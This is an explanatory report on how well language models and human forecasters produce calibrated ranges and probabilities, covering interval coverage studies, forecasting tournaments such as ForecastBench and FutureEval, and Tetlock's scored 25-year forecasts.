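More reasoning usually helped. In the background setting, going from low to high effort raised coverage from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 70% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at 78% with medium effort and fell to 76% with high effort.

The researchers also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. The models widened their ranges as the requested level rose, but by too little, so their coverage fell further below the requested level at the higher levels. When the researchers didn't specify a level, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%, and their interval scores got much worse. It therefore helps to specify a probability when asking a model for a range.

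For older and smaller models, coverage hardly changed with the requested confidence level. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used estimation puzzles whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. When asked for 90% intervals, GPT-4o-mini gave intervals that contained the answer 63% of the time. Its coverage was 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals.

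In Qin and Andriushchenko's results, every model tended to give wider ranges when the middle of its range was further from the truth. A user can therefore take a wide range as a sign of a harder question, even if the range should have been wider.

### Later models do better on some questions

The most encouraging test of models newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the published plans of economics experiments and asked how large the effects would be. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results came out in 2026, and each model answered questions only about papers released after its knowledge cutoff. For five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported effects. For the sixth, GPT-5.1,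 they contained 65.3%, the only shortfall too large to attribute to chance.

GPT-5.1 was also overconfident on the news questions, so the newer models' better results in Vivalt's test probably reflect progress and not just easier questions. But part of the uncertainty in Vivalt's questions is unusually easy to estimate. Some of the gap between a forecast and a reported effect is sampling error, which comes from chance differences in who ended up in the experiment, and a model can often estimate it from the planned number of participants. Where Vivalt had the necessary figures, sampling error accounted for nearly two fifths of GPT-6 Astra's squared error. A model forecasting fertility in 2045 has no similar way to calculate how uncertain it should be.

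Another test on experiments went much worse. *Predictive Credit* scored forecasts of machine-learning results, and found that 80% intervals covered only 45.8% to 53.5% of outcomes. Fuller information about the experiment made the intervals 21% wider on average without any measurable gain in coverage. (The full reference is *Predictive Credit* (2026).)

The software around a model matters too. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside five agent programs on numerical questions that resolved the next day. The model's relative weighted interval score, which combines interval scores at several levels, was between 0.87 and 0.92 in four of the programs and 4.15 in the fifth. A coverage figure therefore describes a model together with its prompt and tools. More evidence should come from ForecastBench, a tournament described in the next section, which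 plans to add questions about quantiles.

### Reading a range from inside the network

A researcher can also estimate a model's range from its activations, without asking the model for one. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried this mainly with Llama-2-7B, a small open model that writes each digit as a separate token. They gave it a series of numbers and had it write the next number 100 times. Then they trained probes to predict the percentiles of those 100 numbers from activations in the last eight layers, taken before the model wrote its first digit. One part of each probe predicts the power of ten, and another predicts the value at that scale.

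On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the numbers the model wrote. On real series, they contained 88.5% when the probe had trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when the datasets were new to it, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series.

These figures measure how well the probe matches the spread of the model's own answers, not how often the intervals contain the true value. Suppose a model forecasts a 2060 population between 9.6 and 9.8 billion in 90 runs out of 100. A perfect probe would report that same range, and if the population turns out to be 10.4 billion, both will be wrong. Piskorz and colleagues did compare the model's and the probe's point forecasts with the real next value, and found the probe about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples. The probe can therefore save computation by replacing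 repeated sampling for forecasts one step ahead, but this result doesn't show that the spread is right.

Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the token probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to each power of ten, then checked them against the truth. The share of intervals containing the true value rose from 63% to 85% for 90% intervals and from 64% to 90% for 99% intervals. The interval score improved at 99% but got worse at 90%, where the penalty for wider intervals outweighed the benefit of fewer misses.

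### How fast should a range widen?

Before the 2060 outcome is known, a user can check whether a model's range for that year is suitably wider than its range for next year.

Suppose a quantity changes each year by an independent, unpredictable amount with standard deviation *σ*. The variances add, so after *h* years the total change has variance *hσ*² and standard deviation *σ*√*h*. A 25-year interval should then be five times as wide as a one-year interval. If the forecaster is also unsure of the trend, the interval has to be wider still, because an error in the yearly trend repeats every year. If that error has standard deviation *τ*, the total variance is *hσ*² + *h*²*τ*². The table gives widths relative to the one-year interval, with *τ* set to a fifth of *σ*. The last column is for a quantity that closes a fifth of the gap to a fixed average each year.

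| Years ahead | Independent changes | Uncertain trend as well | Returns to a fixed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

For a quantity that grows by percentages, such as the size of an economy, the rule applies to the logarithm of the quantity. If the top of the one-year range is 1.04 times the bottom, the top of the 25-year range should be at least 1.22 times the bottom (1.04 to the fifth power).

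The test is to ask the model for 90% intervals 1, 5, 25 and 50 years ahead, in separate runs so that it can't just space out its earlier answers. If its range for world population hardly widens between 5 and 25 years, at least one of the two is wrong, and we can tell without waiting until 2051. The model's 2060 range, which is 1.4 billion wide, passes easily. If the same model put next year's population within 20 million either way, a width of 40 million, and yearly changes were independent, the thirty-three-year range would be only about 230 million wide. The extra width can be reasonable because birth rates stay high or low for years at a time, so most of the uncertainty is in the trend.

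TinyCast, a forecasting model trained on series of numbers, produced 80% intervals that covered only 68% of outcomes over all horizons (*TinyCast*, 2026). It builds a long forecast in blocks and treats the median of each block as if it had happened when forecasting the next, so its ranges widen too little. A language model that settles on one likely path for fertility and reasons only from that path would make much the same mistake.

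But a model can pass the test with ranges that are far too narrow. If all four are a third of the proper width, the ratios between them will still be perfect. The test also doesn't measure whether a range is in the right place. In Lee and colleagues' study of the strategy game FreeCiv, the models' 90% intervals contained between 22% and 77% of the replayed values, depending on the model. At 150 turns ahead, values exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time on average, when 25% would be right. In historical American measles data, they did so 82% of the time at 20 weeks. Most of the quantities in the game grow strongly later on, and a simple forecast based on how they had changed in other games beat every model. Lee and colleagues mostly used the lowest reasoning settings, so more reasoning might have helped, but widening the ranges alone would have been a poor fix for forecasts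 that were too low.

Population intervals can also be centered too high or too low. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares statistical models' past forecasts with the fertility rates that followed. One of these models, BayesTFR, is used for the United Nations' population projections. For countries and regions that started with between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman, the share of its 80% intervals that contained the actual rate fell to about 63% in the last five years of the forecast, and its forecasts were too high. A language model that takes its 2060 range from the United Nations could repeat this error.

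The square-root rule can also be the wrong standard. An unemployment rate tends to return towards an average, as in the last column of the table, so a 25-year range only slightly wider than a five-year one may be correct. Percentages also can't go below 0 or above 100, which limits how wide their ranges can get. Even where uncertainty builds up, the rule can overstate it. In *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026), statistical models that assumed accumulating random changes gave ranges that were close to right one month ahead. Six months ahead, the ranges extended too high, and about 95% of outcomes fell below the forecast 90th percentile.

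### Can a correction from short questions be carried to long ones?

A tester can use questions with known answers to correct intervals that are too narrow. Epstein and colleagues did this with a method called conformal prediction. For each question, the tester measures how far the truth fell outside the interval, counting the distance as negative if the truth was inside. With 99 such questions and a target coverage of 90%, the tester sorts the distances from smallest to largest, takes the 90th, and moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. On the estimation puzzles, this brought coverage close to the stated level and cut GPT-4o-mini's interval score for 99% intervals from 238 to 109.

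The method is mathematically guaranteed to achieve at least the stated coverage on average, however bad the original intervals were. But the guarantee holds only if the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities. Questions about next year and questions about 2060 aren't exchangeable, because the later ones include thirty-two more years in which unexpected events can make a forecast wrong.

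The table shows how much this could matter. Suppose a correction makes a model's one-year intervals exactly right, and the model then widens them by the square-root rule. If the real uncertainty also includes uncertainty about the trend, and errors follow a normal distribution, the model's 90% intervals will cover 76% of outcomes at 25 years and 67% at 50. Adding a fixed amount to every interval, as the basic conformal method does, would help even less that far ahead.

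Evidence from models trained on series of numbers shows no consistent change in calibration as forecasts reach further ahead, so a tester can't assume one. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the calibration error at the worst point of the forecast more than doubled from short to long tasks, but averaging coverage over all points hid this. *Pythia* (2026) reports almost constant coverage for one small model, whose 80% intervals contained between 74.5% and 74.8% of outcomes at every group of horizons. The asylum forecasts' intervals became too wide at longer horizons, so a correction that widened them further would have made their calibration worse.

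A correction may not carry over between subjects, even at the same horizon. GPT-5.5 needs almost no correction on Vivalt's economics experiments, but it was also tested on FreeCiv, where no model's 90% intervals contained the true value more than 77% of the time. Vivalt used high reasoning effort, while Lee and colleagues mostly used low. That may explain some of the difference, but a correction that depends on reasoning effort shouldn't be reused across the two settings either.

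Epstein and colleagues offer another correction that needs no known answers. They suggest that in each run a model behaves as if it had access to only part of the distribution it could have inferred, and gives an interval for that part alone. If those parts are random, the user can ask for a 90% interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. They prove that this recovers the full range as the number of runs grows. It is one of the few corrections that anyone can apply to a forecast for 2060, but like averaging, it can't remove errors that every run shares.

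A tester can also measure the conformal correction separately at one, two and five years to see whether it grows. If it does, the 2060 range probably needs more widening than the five-year range, but the tester can't tell from these data how much more. When forecasts reach too far ahead to have outcomes yet, the tester can only compare them with other forecasts. A later section applies this check to ranges for sea-level rise from panels of models.

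## How do AI systems do in forecasting tournaments, and how far ahead do the questions look?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Most of the evidence comes from two tournaments, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval. Both collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Both began in 2024, so neither has run long enough to grade a forecast made three years ahead.

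### How ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from public data series. One asks whether the number of riots in the Philippines over a coming month will exceed its average for the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A system gives one forecast for each market question. In the design that *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes, it gives up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead.

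The institute's human standard is the median forecast of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Thirty-nine of them forecast once, in July 2024, on a set of 200 questions. Today's systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so their raw Brier scores can't be compared with the superforecasters'.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain how the institute adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on the resolved market questions from their round, and the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. A system that answers other questions in 2026 gets an adjusted score in the same way, and the institute compares the two.

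Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of one effect for the forecaster and another for the question. Suppose an older system did 0.05 worse than the superforecasters on the 2024 questions, and a newer one does 0.06 better than the older one on the 2026 questions. The newer system then comes out 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question. This works only if the older system is equally good in both years, but a model's knowledge goes out of date. To limit the problem, the institute leaves a model out of its estimates of question difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff.

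A new system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, because the institute found that a reliable estimate requires about that much data. By then, only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts from the system's first round have come due. A high rank at that stage therefore shows skill at forecasting weeks ahead, even though the system has also submitted forecasts for ten years ahead.

The leaderboard reports accuracy as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*b*) for a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of *b*. Perfect forecasts get 100 and a constant 50% gets 50. For a single question, the index depends only on the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this but says it doesn't affect the ranking, since a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

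The index can also change without any change in the forecasts. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, while their margin over the market stayed the same. The index fell because the average difficulty of the resolved questions rose, and the institute uses that average to convert margins into index points. Comparing systems on the same day is therefore safer than comparing one system's figures from different months.

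### The parity result of July 2026

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. They extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute tested whether the leading systems were as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from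 xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these gaps was statistically significant, which by convention requires a p-value below 0.05.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which adds systems about ten days after they enter. The institute says the results are more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than with surpassing them. It also warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and that the ranking may change as more questions resolve.

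The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with quantile questions, which ask for values such as the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) spoke to people at the institute and, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November, still linked to the July announcement as evidence that AI had caught up on ForecastBench.

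### Bots against professionals in FutureEval

In FutureEval, people and machines answer the same questions in the same week, so it doesn't have to adjust for different questions. Metaculus's Spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, programs that use language models to forecast. Outside developers ran 111 of them, and Metaculus ran the rest. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their records and clear explanations, answered 99 of the bots' 297 scored questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Each bot had an hour and a half and couldn't see what the Pros had said.

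Metaculus forms a bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Choosing them on separate questions avoids rewarding bots that were merely lucky on the ones used for the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is then

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. This is the difference between the teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. If the Pros gave that outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 59.3%.

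| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0, calculated from the p-value |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the Summer result, compared with 0.247 for Spring. Part of that difference comes from how the tests were run and isn't evidence that the teams were closer to equal in Summer. The Summer test counts gaps in both directions, while the Spring test counts only those in the Pros' favour. Counted in both directions, the Spring p-value would be about 0.49.

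More importantly, a high p-value can come from a small gap, noisy data or both, so it doesn't measure the evidence for equality. The Summer gap of 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935, implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in Spring. The Summer gap was closer to zero, but Metaculus measured it less precisely, so larger true differences remain plausible in both directions.

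The table also shows that reading "not significant" as "equal" can be misleading. The Pros' lead in Q4 2024 wasn't significant, because the interval included zero, but they won clearly in the next two tournaments. To argue for equality, a tester should decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, then check whether the whole interval is within that limit. With a limit of 5 points either way, the Spring result would pass and the Summer result would not. Similarly, the p-value of 0.14 in ForecastBench means that the test didn't find a difference, but there could easily be a real one.

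The series shows a large improvement from Q2 2025 to Spring 2026. The intervals for those two periods are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. The change from Spring to Summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from noise.

A team of the best bots achieved the near-tie, and individual bots are weaker. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in Spring, and four did in Summer. Adding weaker bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 bots in Summer scored −12.08.

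Metaculus's own bots, rather than the leading ones, are the closest match in the tournament to a chatbot that someone asks about the population in 2060. Each searches the news, gives a single model a standard prompt five times and combines the answers. The best of them finished 18th of 173 in Spring. Metaculus ran eight models with both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting scored better for all eight, so it makes sense for a user to choose at least that setting.

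In the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, bots compete with hundreds of people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, one of the platform's simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the Spring 2026 Cup. Many people answer only a few questions, so this overall rank makes the bot look better than it was. It also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle, among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions.

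More elaborate systems do much better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose system came third in the Spring Cup, but describes these results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

### Is the human baseline out of date?

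Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects ForecastBench's comparison of superforecasters with AI systems. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objected that the two groups had never answered the same questions. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. The company also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a database.

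The objection about teamwork is fair and limits what ForecastBench can show, because a median of people working separately is a weaker opponent than a team that shares evidence. FutureEval largely avoids this problem, because its Pros see and discuss one another's forecasts on current questions, and the bot team has still come close to them twice. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's finding that Pros led "by a large margin", which was true of results up to mid-2025 but not of those in 2026.

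FutureEval doesn't resolve the complaint about updating. It scores each forecast only once, when the question closes, so it can't show who would do better at revising a forecast over months. This matters more to an organisation that plans to keep its forecasts current than to someone judging a single answer about 2060.

### Are the systems forecasting or copying the market?

ForecastBench's tournament prompts include a market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices and exactly matched them on 26 of 122 questions. GPT-4.5 was the top model on market questions at the time, but because its forecasts followed the prices so closely, its rank was weak evidence of its own forecasting ability.

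Dominus examined 423,396 resolved market forecasts to see how much the entrants improved on the market price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price given in the prompt, but the scores use the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and more accurate, so the test was harder than Dominus's summary suggests. Against the price in the prompt, Dominus found that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

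The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and they and Cassi are the most likely to have improved on them. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (0.002 to 0.035). Dominus argues that these two results need no correction for multiple tests because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it already topped the same leaderboard.

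The institute also ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Their typical Brier Index was 68.1 when they were given the price, below the 70.9 they would have got by copying it. Without the price, their index fell to 51.5, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%, so most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the price. These models had no search tools, and many are now old, so a current system with search should do better.

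Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but didn't beat the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market trackers. The test used past decisions, so there is a risk of leakage, which the next section discusses.

A sensible forecaster would use a good market price. But few questions about 2060 have an active market, and where a crowd forecast does exist, nobody knows how accurate such crowds are over thirty years. A forecasting record that relies partly on market prices is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model forecasts without them.

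### How far ahead the questions look

The table gives the time from forecast to outcome. The last column is the longest wait that could have ended by early December 2026.

| Tournament | Time from forecast to outcome | Longest graded so far |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | 7 days to 10 years | 1 year |
| ForecastBench, market questions | Varies, sometimes several years | Under 2.5 years |
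| FutureEval, Spring 2026 | Under 5 months | Under 5 months |
| Metaculus Cup, Fall 2026 | About 4 months at most | Under 4 months |

The Cup figure assumes that its questions resolve within the season, which Metaculus lists as running from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027.

Of these tournaments, only ForecastBench collects AI systems' forecasts for five or more years ahead, and none of those has come due. Its first round, in July 2024, included three-year forecasts due in July 2027, five-year forecasts due in July 2029 and ten-year forecasts due in July 2034. The results will be for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are already several generations old.

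Results on ForecastBench's longer market questions are also skewed until all of the questions have resolved. Dominus counted 90 market questions in the superforecasters' set, of which 57 had resolved by August 2026. A question such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. "Yes" answers are therefore overrepresented among the long questions resolved so far, and a system that leans towards "yes" will look better on them than it should.

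### What changes with time and subject

Each dataset question in ForecastBench covers up to eight dates, so the benchmark is well suited to measuring how accuracy falls as the dates get further away. The leaderboard doesn't show this decline because it combines the dates into one score.

Market prices give a rough idea of how much accuracy improves in even a short time. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.084 for the price in the prompt and 0.077 for the price ten days later, so ten days of news removed about 9% of the error. The effect would probably be larger on more uncertain questions, because half of these market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little for news to change.

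How well a language model forecasts without search depends on how long ago its training data ended. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes results from Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions drawn from daily news. Over four years, performance fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones as the models' knowledge aged. Giving the models news articles reduced the decline but didn't remove it. These questions were about events that had already happened. A forecast for 2060 has a further disadvantage, because the model can't look up news from the 2050s.

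The bots' probabilities were systematically off even on questions a few months ahead. Metaculus partly corrected them by fitting a logistic curve to the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, which improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. As with prediction intervals, a curve that works for questions a few months ahead may be wrong for questions about 2060.

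Results also varied by question type. Metaculus found that the Spring 2026 bot team lost to the Pros by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but beat them by 3.5 on numerical questions. A year earlier, the bots had lost by more than 14 points on all three types. The 2026 tournament had few questions of each type, including only nine multiple-choice questions, so the order of the types could easily change. If the bots' lead on numerical questions lasted, it would be good news for population forecasts.

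Forecasts about AI itself give the clearest reason for caution. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI has since solved one. One such surprise is weak evidence of a flawed method, because events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters' method is wrong for this subject. Many questions about 2060 depend on AI progress, so the same error could affect forecasts about wages, energy use or medicine.

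Human crowds also forecast some subjects worse than others. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of forecasts made hours to years ahead on about a million resolved questions and contracts. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An AI system that relies on crowd forecasts could inherit that bias, though the study wasn't about AI.

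### What a good short-range record implies for 2060

A system that does well in these tournaments can find relevant facts, estimate how often similar events have happened and turn the result into a sensible probability. A forecast for 2060 requires the same skills, so a poor tournament record is a good reason to distrust a system's long-range forecasts. But a system with a good record can still make large errors in long-range forecasts, because some mistakes barely affect a three-month forecast but badly distort a thirty-year one.

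Suppose a type of disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a model's forecasts assume a 1% chance. For the next three months, the true probability is 0.5% and the model's forecast is 0.25%. By FutureEval's formula, the model would lose an average of 0.1 points per question against a forecaster who knew the true rate. The Spring 2026 interval extended 3.6 points either side of the average, so a tournament of that size could not detect the error. Over thirty-three years, the true probability is 49% and the model's forecast is 28%. The expected loss would then be 9.3 points per question, about as large as the bots' deficit in late 2024.

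The standard prompt for Metaculus's bots tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for questions that close within months, but it can mislead a model about the distant future. Slow changes will have more than three decades to add up by 2060, so a model that favours the status quo as strongly for that year will give too little probability to a world very different from today's.

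## Can the past test forecasts made decades ahead?

Researchers can check forecasts that people wrote down decades ago against what happened, although few of those forecasts are precise enough to grade. They can't yet test language models this way, because today's models have been trained on accounts of what happened next. Models trained only on old text could avoid this problem, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published a scored set of probability forecasts from one.

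### How people did over 25 years

The best evidence about human forecasters comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment. He collected forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, once the last outcomes were known. Both groups judged how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes, whether by secession, force or negotiation.

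Fifteen of the 47 counted as specialists on nuclear proliferation because of their careers or publications, and nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists on borders. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score for assigning every case a probability equal to the frequency of change that followed, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Subject | Years ahead | Cases that changed | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
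|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores worsen over longer horizons partly because changes become more common, which makes the questions harder for everyone. Comparing each score with that of a forecast that simply uses the base rate allows for this. On questions about borders, forecasters had about a third less error than the base-rate forecast at five years, but only a little over a tenth less at 25. The proliferation specialists still had about half the base-rate forecast's error at 25 years.

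The forecasters showed skill that far ahead, where some sceptics had expected none, but Tetlock and colleagues made the task easier by deliberately choosing slow-moving subjects, in which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years. World population is also slow-moving, so the result is mildly encouraging for the 2060 question. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of technology or elections.

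### What the area under the curve leaves out

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUROC), as described in the first section. Suppose a government acted on every forecast above some threshold. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of real events the government would catch against the share of non-events that would set off a false alarm. At a threshold of 30%, the specialists' five-year forecasts would have caught 82% of proliferation events and set off false alarms on 4% of non-events. The area under the curve is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

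On proliferation, the specialists' area fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and the non-specialists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' areas fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

On average, specialists gave a 25-year probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. If every specialist had divided every probability by ten, those averages would have been 7% and 1%, and the forecasts would have been useless as probabilities. The area would still have been 0.97, because it depends only on ranking.

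Tetlock and colleagues measured calibration separately, and the miscalibration part of the Brier score was only 0.002 for specialists in both subjects. That corresponds to a typical gap of four or five percentage points between the forecast probability and how often the event happened. But 65% of forecasts were zero, mostly for countries that were never likely to change, and these easy cases keep the figure low. At 25 years, forecasters as a group overestimated proliferation by 6 points and underestimated border changes by 3. They could answer only in steps of ten points and were told to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%, so the study can't show whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 4% one.

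The proliferation figures also depend on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear. At five years the only event was Pakistan's tests in 1998, so the 82% means that nine of the eleven specialists in 1997 gave Pakistan at least 30%. With so few events, a difference between 0.98 and 0.97 is meaningless. The gap between specialists and non-specialists is better supported, because it appears at every horizon.

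### Why specialists did better on bombs than on borders

Tetlock and colleagues favour the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when a subject has regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. A country needs a known set of things to build a nuclear bomb, including money, technology and leaders who think it worth the sanctions, and someone who has studied the subject can check for each. But borders change for many different reasons, and a person who knows Quebec well may know little about Eritrea.

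The average forecasts for each country fit this account. Specialists gave the three countries that went nuclear probabilities of between 71% and 75%, while non-specialists gave them between 51% and 54%. Specialists also gave lower probabilities to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, which had the means or dangerous neighbours but other reasons to hold back. Their largest error was on Iran, which they gave 52%.

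It is hard to say whether 52% was a bad forecast for Iran, because we saw only one of the ways events could have gone. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, and the specialists' lead grew slightly. When they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had built one too, the lead shrank but did not disappear.

The ranking of forecasters on nuclear war is less reliable because it depends on one outcome. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. None were used, so the specialists got the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06 over the 10- and 25-year questions together. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody knows how close the world came to such a war.

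### Why so few old forecasts can be graded

Tetlock's forecasts are unusual in having stated probabilities and clear terms. Open Philanthropy looked for other large, varied collections of forecasts reaching at least ten years ahead and found none free of serious flaws. In March 2023 it updated its review to point readers to Tetlock's 25-year results. Even forecasts without the vague wording and conflicting sources described in the first section can be hard to learn from.

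A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was just under 6.2 billion, so the forecast was only about 3% too high. But it gave no range or probability, so we can't tell whether the forecasters knew how uncertain to be. To judge their skill, we would also need to compare the forecast with a simple alternative, such as extending the 1970s trend in a straight line.

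Open Philanthropy also commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, which shows how a grading rule can spoil the result. The study treated each forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast, from 1975, described the antennas deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already there in 1972. In another, from 1978, the predicted share of working-age Canadian women with jobs in 1990 was 55.2%. The true share was 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had first reached 55% in 1985. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though the forecasts collected for it might still be useful with a better grading rule.

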